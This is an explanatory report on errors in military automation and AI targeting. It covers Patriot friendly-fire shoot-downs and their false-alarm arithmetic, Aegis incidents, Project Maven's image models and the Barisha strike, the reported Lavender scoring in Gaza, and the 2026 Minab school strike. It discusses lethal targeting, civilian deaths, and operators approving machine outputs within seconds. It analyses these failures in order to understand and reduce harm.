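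There were about 60 Patriot batteries, so the task force put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". Multiplying flights by batteries gives a rough figure:

41,000 flights × 60 batteries ≈ 2.5 million observations

The true number of observations might be lower, because no battery could see every flight, or higher, because a battery could classify the same aircraft several times. If the software wrongly labels a friendly aircraft as a missile once in a million observations, it will produce about 2.5 false alarms on average. If the errors are independent, there is a 92% chance of at least one. The table shows how likely an alarm is to be a real missile at different error rates, assuming that the software also detects all nine real missiles.

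| Error rate per observation | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 25 | 26% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 78% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 97% |

The middle row is close to what happened. American Patriot units fired at 11 targets, nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 82% of the engagements were against real missiles. The software must still have erred more than once in a million observations, because crews also saw false tracks that they did not fire at.

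The count of enemy missiles is also debatable. The Arms Control Association reports that Patriots did not engage another 14 Iraqi missiles, some of which were out of range or apparently harmless. If the software had raised an alarm for all 23 missiles, the share of real alarms in the middle row would rise to 90%.

The same software would have been much more trustworthy in the war its automatic mode was designed for. With 900 enemy missiles instead of nine, and the same 2.5 false alarms, 99.7% of alarms would be real. The task force similarly wrote that a largely automatic system and operators trained to trust it would suit heavy missile attacks, but were a poor match for Iraq. To judge how far to trust an alarm, a crew therefore needs to know how many friendly and enemy objects are in the sky, as well as the error rate measured in testing.

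Ordinary testing could not have confirmed such a low error rate either. To show with 95% confidence that errors occur less than once in a million observations, testers would need about three million observations in a row without an error. A war with 60 batteries can produce that many observations in a month. Errors may also cluster, for instance when two radars stay close together and keep producing ghost tracks, and an average rate would not show this.

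### Were the losses inevitable?

Three theories offer different explanations for the shoot-downs, and each suggests a different remedy.

The sociologist Charles Perrow called some accidents "normal" because they are bound to happen in certain systems. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to intervene. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applies this idea to the Patriot shoot-downs, and Hawley also considers such incidents normal accidents. The loss of the F/A-18 fits the theory well. A false track, a standby setting, a misunderstood order and a jet in the wrong place combined to cause it, and the sequence was over very quickly. If Perrow is right, better training or software can make such accidents rarer, but ruling them out would require simpler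 or slower systems.

The theory fits the Tornado shootdown less well, because several of its causes were already known. *Machine Failing* quotes Scharre's later finding that operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army had neither corrected the fault nor included it in training. The encrypted IFF system had also performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

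A rival school studies high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carrier decks, nuclear submarines and air traffic control, which run dangerous technology with few accidents. Members of these organisations constantly look for small errors and defer to whoever has the most expertise. Hawley thinks that Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. Their training emphasised rote drills, and the Army moved operators to other jobs before they had become proficient. The head of Army air defence described a crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" when he asked for help in 2004.

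*Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, since they had little time and little data with which to overrule the software. Better crews might still have waited a few more seconds before firing at the Tornado, or asked why no other unit had seen the missile. Hawley doubts, however, that people can reliably supervise a nearly autonomous system, however well the Army trains them. He also notes that some high-reliability organisations had to build subcultures that put them at odds with the larger organisations around them.

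In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding looks for earlier causes in how armed forces buy software. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials fix the requirements first, and a contractor then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. Operators try it only near the end, when major changes are slow and expensive. Ding argues that this leads to accidents because it produces confusing controls, hides faults that operators would have found early, and leaves known faults uncorrected. Hawley told Ding that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

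For contrast, Ding describes software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights out of Kabul in 2021. An Air Force team called Kessel Run had developed it in short cycles with its users. When the number of flights overwhelmed the software, the team made several fixes within 12 hours as users reported what they needed.

Ding's theory explains better than its rivals why the Army and its contractors left known faults in place. It also explains how rules from a nuclear defence system ended up in a weapon used where friendly aircraft were flying. But Ding examined only three accidents and one success, so the comparison cannot show how often waterfall projects produce safe systems. Kessel Run's software planned flights in a single operation, and Ding accepts that its methods may not suit systems such as nuclear command.

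The Army's decisions about how to use Patriot contributed to the shoot-downs, as did procurement. Patriot had a semi-automatic mode from the start, and the Army originally instructed crews to use it. Officers later made automatic mode the default, sent a battery to war without its communications equipment, and improvised the standby practice within days. The contractor could have designed a safer automatic mode, but the Army chose to rely on the one it had. The theories are therefore partly complementary. The shoot-downs resulted from a combination of development flaws, poor preparation by the Army and, for the F/A-18, an interaction that would have been hard to foresee.

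### The Navy's different approach with Aegis

Comparing Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system offers a partial test of how much the organisation operating a system matters. Both can track aircraft and missiles, identify them and launch interceptors without human input, but CSET found that the two services used them very differently. The Army's guidance, training and success in 1991 encouraged crews to trust Patriot. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might malfunction and advised sending aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply.

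Aegis also gives its crew finer control. They have separate settings for IFF queries, identification, the removal of false tracks and automatic firing, and can switch on some of the identification settings without others. Patriot's automatic mode had few such intermediate steps.

The Navy's approach did not prevent the cruiser USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and under extreme stress, reported that it was descending like an attacking fighter. Their error was almost the opposite of the Patriot crews', because they disregarded correct information from Aegis.

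CSET concludes that Aegis worked correctly, but Ding disputes whether that is the right standard. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to work it out by comparing altitudes. An engineer at the contractor had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator that would show this. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for an American jet that was landing far away. If so, when the crew asked about the old number, they received accurate data about the jet instead of the airliner.

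In a similar error in December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18 returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman and narrowly missed a second. There were no deaths or major injuries. The jets had appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ships had entered the Red Sea only a week earlier. They had come under drone and missile attack hours before the incident, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

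The U.S. Navy's summary of its investigation blames a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not challenge a mistaken decision strongly enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also cites a long pattern of equipment failures. After the incident, the Navy spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. A culture that favours human judgement evidently helps less when the crew is tired or rushed and the screen shows them little useful information. It may still be the better approach, but there are no published figures for how often each system misidentifies an aircraft, so nobody can tell from these incidents which service has the lower error rate.

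### What the Army changed, and what it cost

The most effective and most drastic measure came after the second shoot-down, when the Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units then needed specific permission for each shot. A ballistic missile usually arrives too quickly for that, so Patriot was in effect out of the war. It made no more launches, and luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If it had, the restriction that protected aircraft could have let a missile hit troops, as at Dhahran. The Air Force still held the authority over Patriot launches when Hawley wrote in 2017.

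The Army later replaced the standby practice with a control called Weapon Safe. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, explains that operators using it must explicitly consent to engaging each track. This gives them the pause commanders wanted in 2003, without an ambiguous order that could end it by accident. But Weapon Safe does not make the tracks more accurate, and a crew that believes a false track can still consent to engaging it.

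Other changes addressed the crews' judgement. The Army added checks to the chain of command for engagements and put incidents like those of 2003 into training. Instructors began teaching operators to question the system's classifications. In Hawley's view, the most important change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot could be wrong.

The Army did not make training much longer. Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory tried a course in which experts coached operators through repeated, focused practice. The results were good, and units became able to buy extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. After a later operational test, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester reported that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

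In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested upgrades to Patriot's software. They were most common when a test departed from its script and operators faced an unfamiliar situation. Training on known incidents had apparently taught crews to recognise those incidents but not prepared them well for new ones.

Since then there has been no confirmed case of a Patriot shooting down a friendly aircraft in combat, but there have been suspected ones. DefenseMirror reported that in August 2024 Ukraine investigated whether a Patriot had downed one of its F-16s. After Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during the 2026 war with Iran, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reported that the general consensus pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot. But TWZ relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti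 fighter jet was responsible, an explanation that also fitted the damage to one of the aircraft. Patriot's history makes it easy to suspect, but investigators who assume an old error has returned may overlook a different one.

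## Target-finding software in Somalia, Syria and Gaza

Unlike Patriot, newer target-finding software relies on trained models. Armed forces have used such models since at least December 2017 to look for people and vehicles to attack. That month, the American programme Project Maven sent image models to Somalia, Iraq and Syria. In Gaza, Israel reportedly used a different kind of model, Lavender, to rank people as suspected militants. In both cases a person decided whether to attack, so the effect of an error depended on what that person could see and how long they looked.

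### How an image model marks a vehicle or person

A drone's video is a rapid series of still pictures, or frames. Maven's early models assessed each frame separately, as Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about the programme, explained to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. A typical system of this kind works in five steps:

1. The model calculates how strongly each of many overlapping regions of the frame resembles a vehicle, a person or another type of object in its training pictures.
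2. The software discards regions that score below a threshold and merges the overlapping ones that remain, because a single truck usually sets off several.
3. It draws a box around each remaining region and adds a label.
4. A tracking program links the boxes from frame to frame, so that an operator can follow one vehicle.
5. A person looks at the marked object and decides what to do about it.

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) relays an account of soldiers in North Carolina in 2020 who were studying satellite images that an AI program had just scanned. The program flagged a decommissioned tank as a possible target and prompted them to confirm it. When they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

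In Somalia, the boxes that the software drew on the video flickered at first. If the confidence threshold is 0.8 and a truck scores 0.82, 0.78 and 0.81 in three successive frames, its box will appear, vanish and reappear. The models also marked far too many things. The analysts found the marks distracting and soon stopped using the software. Developers can stop the flicker by keeping a box on the screen through short gaps, which makes the video easier to watch but hides a sign that the model is unsure.

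Other failures give no sign. When the model misses a person, the screen looks the same as it would if nobody were there. When it labels a farm vehicle as a military one, the box looks the same as a correct box. The mark can also hide evidence that an operator needs. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's staff had to choose between an open box and a solid blob, which could cover whatever a person was carrying on their shoulder. Even a correct label may leave out the most important fact, such as who is inside a vehicle.

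### How accurate the image models have been

The most widely cited figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to a March 2026 article in Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in those data, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%.

The first generation of models had performed worse, with a detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, takes these figures from Manson's book.

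| System | Conditions | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First Maven models | New terrain | Below 30%, at times below 10% |
| Air Force test program (2021) | New sensor and angle | About 25% |
| Maven (published 2024) | Overall | About 60% |
| Maven (published 2024) | Bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% |
| Human analysts (published 2024) | Overall | 84% |

A model can miss real targets or mark false ones, and a single accuracy figure can hide the difference. Suppose there are 100 vehicles in an area, and a model finds 60 of them but also marks 40 sheds and rocks as vehicles. It has found 60% of the vehicles, and 60% of its marks are right. With a higher threshold, it might find only 40 vehicles and mark five other objects, so it would find 40% of the vehicles but 89% of its marks would be right. A unit worried about ambush needs to know the share of vehicles found, while a commander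 choosing targets needs to know the share of marks that are right. The published 60% does not come with enough detail to tell which it is. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, is clearer about the early period in Somalia, when more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

A model that is worse than an analyst at finding objects can still help the analyst. People who watch drone video all day miss things, and during one live raid in Somalia a Maven model detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. If analysts miss 16% of objects, the model misses 40%, and the misses are independent, both will miss only 6.4% of objects. The benefit will be smaller in practice because fog and camouflage affect both people and models. The model also adds false marks, which somebody has to reject.

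In the 2021 Air Force test, an experimental targeting program was overconfident when given unfamiliar data. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account. The program had first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence rating was 90%.

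An operator who relied on that score would expect one in ten identifications to be wrong, when in fact three in four would be. Simpson blamed the training data, which is a reasonable explanation for this case of distribution shift, since both the angle and the number of missiles had changed. But he could give that explanation only because testers knew the right answers. A crew in the field would have seen a high score and had no reason to look for a cause. The obvious remedy is to collect more varied pictures, but this is harder for armed forces than for makers of driverless cars, who can photograph pedestrians from any angle. Pictures of an opponent's missiles are scarce, so developers increasingly generate artificial ones.

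Retraining is another remedy, and Maven's staff used it in Ukraine in 2022. Manson says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that the models had not been adapted to snow or tanks, so the Americans gathered new satellite images and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight. This evidently helped, because an American corps was soon passing the Ukrainians dozens of possible targets on some days and, according to Kraus, 267 on the busiest. But after a model is retrained, what analysts had learned about its weak spots may no longer be true.

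A more cautious approach is to limit AI to narrow tasks. Air Force official Cropsey argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators then keep a good sense of what the results should look like and can check them. Such checks would probably have caught the worst of the early false marks in Somalia, where analysts could see that the software was marking everything, but they offer less protection against a plausible mark on the wrong car.

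All these figures are for models at least two years old, and image models have improved since. Maven may now be far more accurate than 60%. The Pentagon could show whether it is by publishing current results for each type of terrain. In March 2026 Manson was still asking for examples of where the algorithms were reliable and where commanders had decided not to rely on them.

### The strike at Barisha in 2019

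In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance aircraft and sensors were watching the compound. About 300 metres away, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo were driving their friend Barakat, a farm worker, home from an olive press. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected their car, which the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit the car, killing both of Barakat's friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

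On this account, the image model correctly detected a vehicle, and the error came afterwards, when someone treated the vehicle as a threat. An accuracy test would count the detection as a success, so even a model with a perfect score on such tests would have marked the vehicle.

Better detection may even have made the outcome worse. Without Maven, human observers might never have noticed the car, and it might have driven on. But if the car had been full of armed men, the same detection could have saved American lives by preventing them from reaching the raiding force unseen. Software that finds more vehicles without showing who is in them means commanders must judge more often whether a vehicle is a threat, and during a raid they must decide quickly.

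The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. After the American broadcaster NPR investigated the case, the military opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what label the software gave the car, what else the commander knew, or whether anyone tried to find out who was inside. Without those facts, other units using Maven could not learn much from the case either.

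One practical safeguard would be a rule that a software detection starts a search for other evidence and cannot justify an attack by itself. This rule would have slowed the response at Barisha, and troops who thought they were about to come under fire might reasonably object to it. Recording the software's mark, the time and the commander's reasons would cause much less delay. The record would not have protected the men in the car, but it would have let reviewers see in 2019 how the detection led to the attack.

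### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether target-finding software makes harm to civilians more or less common. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the investigation, tried to answer this by comparing American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. Manson dates its arrival at Baledogle, an air base used by American special forces, to December 2017. Airwars had records of alleged American strikes going back to 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny gives the results, from which the deaths per strike follow by division:

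| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which is 35 more than before. The other 19 deaths came from a higher toll per strike.

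Maven could have contributed to both increases. It was meant partly to find more targets and speed up attacks, so it may have led to more strikes, and wrong marks may have made some of them more harmful. But the rules of the campaign changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Each of these changes could have raised the number of strikes, the harm per strike, or both.

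The number of strikes was already rising before Maven arrived. The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*, which also uses Airwars data, gives 19 strikes for 2016. If the two counts use the same definition, about 45 of the 64 strikes in the "before" period happened outside that year, presumably nearly all in 2017. Strikes then averaged about 76 a year in the two years after Maven arrived. This looks more like a trend that began with the change of rules than a jump caused by software at the end of 2017. The rules had also changed earlier, in 2016, when the Obama administration allowed strikes to protect African troops as well as American ones.

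The starting date is also a problem. Kraus reports that the special operators in Somalia found Maven useless and disconnected it. In Manson's words, it "may as well have been in a closet". They started using it again only after a contractor had worked alongside them and adjusted it. Maven was therefore in Somalia but unused for part of the "after" period, and could not have caused any of the harm in those months.

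At least one deadly error in that period has a well-documented human explanation. In 2018 a missile strike near El Buur killed a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter. *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2023) reports that the military's own review found that analysts had felt pressure to carry out the strike as quickly as possible and disagreed about who was in the vehicle and how many people there were. According to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, an analyst who served in Somalia that year told The Intercept that there was "almost no quality control" on the vetting of strikes. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Loose vetting would have made harm more likely with or without an image model, and would also have let more of a model's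 errors through.

The difference between the two periods may also be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying rate had been the same in both periods, a gap that large would still appear roughly a quarter of the time. The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American forces killed 91 to 167 civilians there in nearly 19 years, counting only incidents with fair or confirmed evidence. The US military accepts five deaths. The study's minimum for just four of those years is 104, which is above Airwars' low estimate of 91 for the whole period, so Shabibi probably counted some incidents with weaker evidence or used revised records.

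The result may also depend on the period chosen. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* cites an Airwars finding that strikes that harmed civilians in Somalia fell by 75% after the Covid-19 pandemic began in 2020. If the military was still using Maven there, something else must have had a larger effect on civilian harm.

The study therefore cannot separate Maven's effect from the effects of looser rules and a growing campaign. The Intercept acknowledges this, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The article claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but the same gaps in the data leave open the possibility that harm would have risen further without Maven.

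Supporters of the technology have no better evidence. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. In 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul that did not involve Maven killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later wrote that they would have lived if the military had used AI to analyze drone video sooner. An image model might have spotted the children near the car, but the claim is a guess because nobody ran the software on that video.

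The Pentagon could produce a much better study from its own records. Maven had spread to more than 60 sites by the end of 2018. If units began using it at different times, researchers could compare strikes made with and without it in the same months and under the same rules. They would need a log of which strikes used Maven, and the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in 2024 suggests that the military did not always keep one. By 2025, however, the agency running Maven was putting a standard disclosure on intelligence products made with AI, Airwars reports. If that disclosure stays attached until the strike, investigators will at least know which cases to examine.

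### How a scoring model ranks people

A scoring model assigns a number to a person using records about their phone, contacts and movements. An operator can look at what an image model has marked, but has no picture to compare with this score.

Developers start with two lists, one of people they believe belong to an armed group and one of people they believe do not. They turn each person's records into features, such as how often the person changes phones or which chat groups they belong to. The model learns which features are more common among the supposed members. It then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble those members, and officials choose the score above which a person is listed as a suspected member.

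Suppose a simple model adds 40 points for being in a chat group with a known fighter, 25 for changing phones often and 20 for moving house often. A fighter who does all three scores 85, but so does a man who lost his home and phone in the bombing and belongs to a neighbourhood chat group that happens to include a fighter. Real models combine many more features in less obvious ways, but they have the same weakness, because war often makes ordinary people's behaviour look more like that of people in hiding.

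Errors can also enter before training starts. If the list of known members includes police officers or rescue workers employed by the same authority, the model will learn to give people like them high scores. It will still do well when developers test it against that list, because the list contains the same mistake. After training, a fighter's phone may pass to a relative, who inherits its history and therefore its score. An analyst who sees only a name and a high score cannot detect either error.

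### Lavender and its reported use in Gaza

The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in +972 Magazine in April 2024, relying on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Abraham also quoted a book by the head of an Israeli intelligence unit. The book suggested features for such a system, including sharing a chat group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses.

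At one stage, Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred early in the war, found that about 90% were correctly linked to Hamas, and then allowed wide use of the lists. One source described spending 20 seconds on each target, doing dozens a day, and having "zero added-value as a human" except as a stamp of approval. Airwars also quotes this remark.

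The Israeli military denies this account. It said in 2024 that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check whether each target is lawful.

The two sides may partly be describing the same thing, since software that cross-references records can also rank the people in them. But they contradict each other on whether the software predicted membership and whether analysts made real checks. The officers gave specific and broadly consistent details, and they had little to gain by describing their own work so unflatteringly. But they were anonymous, and outsiders have not been able to inspect the software or its records. The 10% figure is the reported result of an internal check whose method is mostly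 unknown. No official case has provided the missing evidence. Airwars noted in March 2026 that Israel had never officially acknowledged killing civilians in strikes for which AI had identified the targets.

### What a 10% error rate means for 37,000 people

If 10% of Lavender's 37,000 marks were wrong, it wrongly marked 3,700 people. This is not a count of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and some attacks killed many people who were not on it.

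The rate is uncertain because it came from a sample. With a random sample of 300, a result of 10% would be consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The definition of a correct mark makes a bigger difference. A check for links to Hamas may count a clerk in its civil administration as correct, even though the laws of war would normally protect that clerk from attack. The share of people who were not lawful targets could then be well above 10%.

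A system can make this many errors while classifying nearly every civilian correctly. Gaza had about 2.2 million people, so 3,700 wrong marks amount to fewer than two per thousand residents. The same arithmetic explains Patriot's false alarms. Lowering the threshold raises the share of marks that are wrong, because the model's identifications of the added people are less certain. If officials added another 10,000 people and 30% of those marks were wrong, there would be 6,700 wrong marks out of 47,000, or 14%.

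The average also hides who the 3,700 are. A model's errors fall on people whose records resemble those of fighters for some innocent reason. In the following invented example, a list with an overall error rate of 10% is wrong about most of the people in one group:

| People on the list | Marked | Wrongly marked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives, rescue workers and owners of second-hand phones | 5,000 | 2,900 | 58% |
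| Everyone else | 32,000 | 800 | 2.5% |
| Total | 37,000 | 3,700 | 10% |

Abraham's sources said Lavender's actual errors involved similar groups, including police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people with the same name as a militant. They did not give an error rate for each group.

Patterned errors also repeat when analysts run the model again with new data and get a second list. A rescue worker whose calls resemble a fighter's will appear on both lists, so the second looks like confirmation. If the errors were random, the second list would contain mostly different civilians, and analysts could find many of the errors by comparing the two. Retraining can make patterned errors more common if officials have added the people the model marked to the list of known members.

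Officers could in theory catch these errors with a short check, but only if they checked for the right thing. Abraham's sources said that officers used their 20 seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women fighters. This would catch the error if a fighter's phone had passed to his sister, but not if it had passed to his brother, and it would miss nearly every error involving a policeman, a rescue worker or a man with a militant's name.

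Longer checks would not have required many analysts. At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 marks takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours, which twenty analysts working eight hours a day could finish in 39 days. The officers more likely rushed because of the demand for targets than because they lacked analysts. American targeting faces similar pressure. Manson describes one officer rapidly approving Maven's suggestions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media (2026), she reports that adding language models raised the number of targets the Maven Smart System could process from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day, while the ability to cross-check them has been eroding.

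As with any second check, the extra minutes would help only if they brought in new evidence, such as a recent recording of the person's voice or a report from someone who knows who now has the phone. Officials could also separately test the model's accuracy on the groups it is most likely to mark wrongly, and stop using the scores for any group with a high error rate. They could do this without knowing how the model reached any of its scores.

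## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The building had once been part of the naval base next door, and American records still listed it as a military site. The error therefore began with an outdated record, unlike the errors reported in Gaza, which came from scores a model gave to people. Anonymous officials have told journalists that the Maven Smart System recommended the site for attack and that people then approved it. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of the evidence about the American side comes from leaks.

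### The strike and the death toll

The fullest account of the morning is the Associated Press (AP) investigation *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school learned that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and phoned parents to collect their children early. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they were waiting for their own father. Ten minutes after he and his son left, he heard the explosions. AP's analysis of satellite images shows that the attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, which contained both the school and a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force.

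The missiles were almost certainly American. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school that day, and no other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. The UN Human Rights Council's independent fact-finding mission said two cruise missiles hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). AP could not verify the number.

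The best-supported death toll is 157. Airwars spent months checking identities and has named 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or under, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. It puts the full toll at between 157 and 168. The UN mission reported the same total and the same number of children, so it may have drawn on Airwars' work. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 schoolchildren.

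The higher figures come mainly from Iranian state media, which soon settled on 168. In March, American newspapers quoted a state-media figure of at least 175, and CNN later quoted one of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. Early counts were hard to check because many bodies were unrecognisable, Iran had shut down the internet, and the authorities had not published a list of names. The government also had a reason to keep the number 168, which its footballers wore on pins at the World Cup. The chair of the UN mission also spoke of more than 168 dead in March, as UN News (2026) reported, before the mission settled on the lower figure.

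### A school recorded as a military site

Iranian authorities fenced off the building and turned it into a school more than a decade ago. Satellite images from 2013 show it as part of the base, while images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate school entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. By 2018, a satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Erfan's newsletter is partisan, and its headline is overstated, because the Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI or anything else.

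In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. This tool was not linked to the military's official database for developing targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its record.

The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The problem affected Syria as well as Iran, and in the mid-2010s some of the Syrian target data were 10 or 20 years old.

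Accounts differ on how the record labeled the building. The Los Angeles Times' sources described a naval facility. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person said officials had identified the building as a factory, and another knew of an arms depot target in the same area. The different labels would point to different errors. If the building kept the label of the whole compound, perhaps nobody had assessed it separately since the fence went up. If it had its own entry as a factory, someone had assessed it and reached the wrong conclusion.

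Old imagery may not have been the main problem either. The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019, at least a year after the pitch and playground markings became visible. A reviewer might have recognised a school even in the old imagery, but would have had less reason to ask what the building was after reading "naval facility".

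Errors of this kind build up without anyone making a new mistake, because buildings change use while their records stay the same. If every site has the same small chance of changing each year, then

share of records out of date = 1 − (1 − yearly chance of change)^years since last check

If 0.2% of the military sites on a list became civilian each year, 2% of the records would be wrong after ten years without checks, or 20 on a list of 1,000. These numbers are invented, and the real rate for Iran is unknown. A strike on one of those 20 sites would not expose the other 19 errors unless someone then checked the remaining records.

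### What Maven and its language model did

Staff using the Maven Smart System can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program. Semafor compares choosing a target in it to ordering a takeaway from a menu of suggestions. Maven also uses Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, to scan and summarise relevant documents.

According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg report, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. The Pentagon has not explained how Maven chooses or ranks sites, but a Guard naval base about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz would be an obvious target early in a war with Iran. Maven therefore seems to have processed a false record correctly, and the accuracy of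 its image recognition may have made no difference.

An investigator who tested only the software might find nothing wrong with it. Former officials cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) similarly say that AI-supported systems largely worked as programmed.

Claude's role is less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But sources told The New York Times, according to Futurism, that Claude works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers, and Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* adds that it does not explicitly create targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets. The narrower description is more plausible. American and Israeli forces struck just over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours,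 so The Decoder's figure may credit Claude with the whole system's output.

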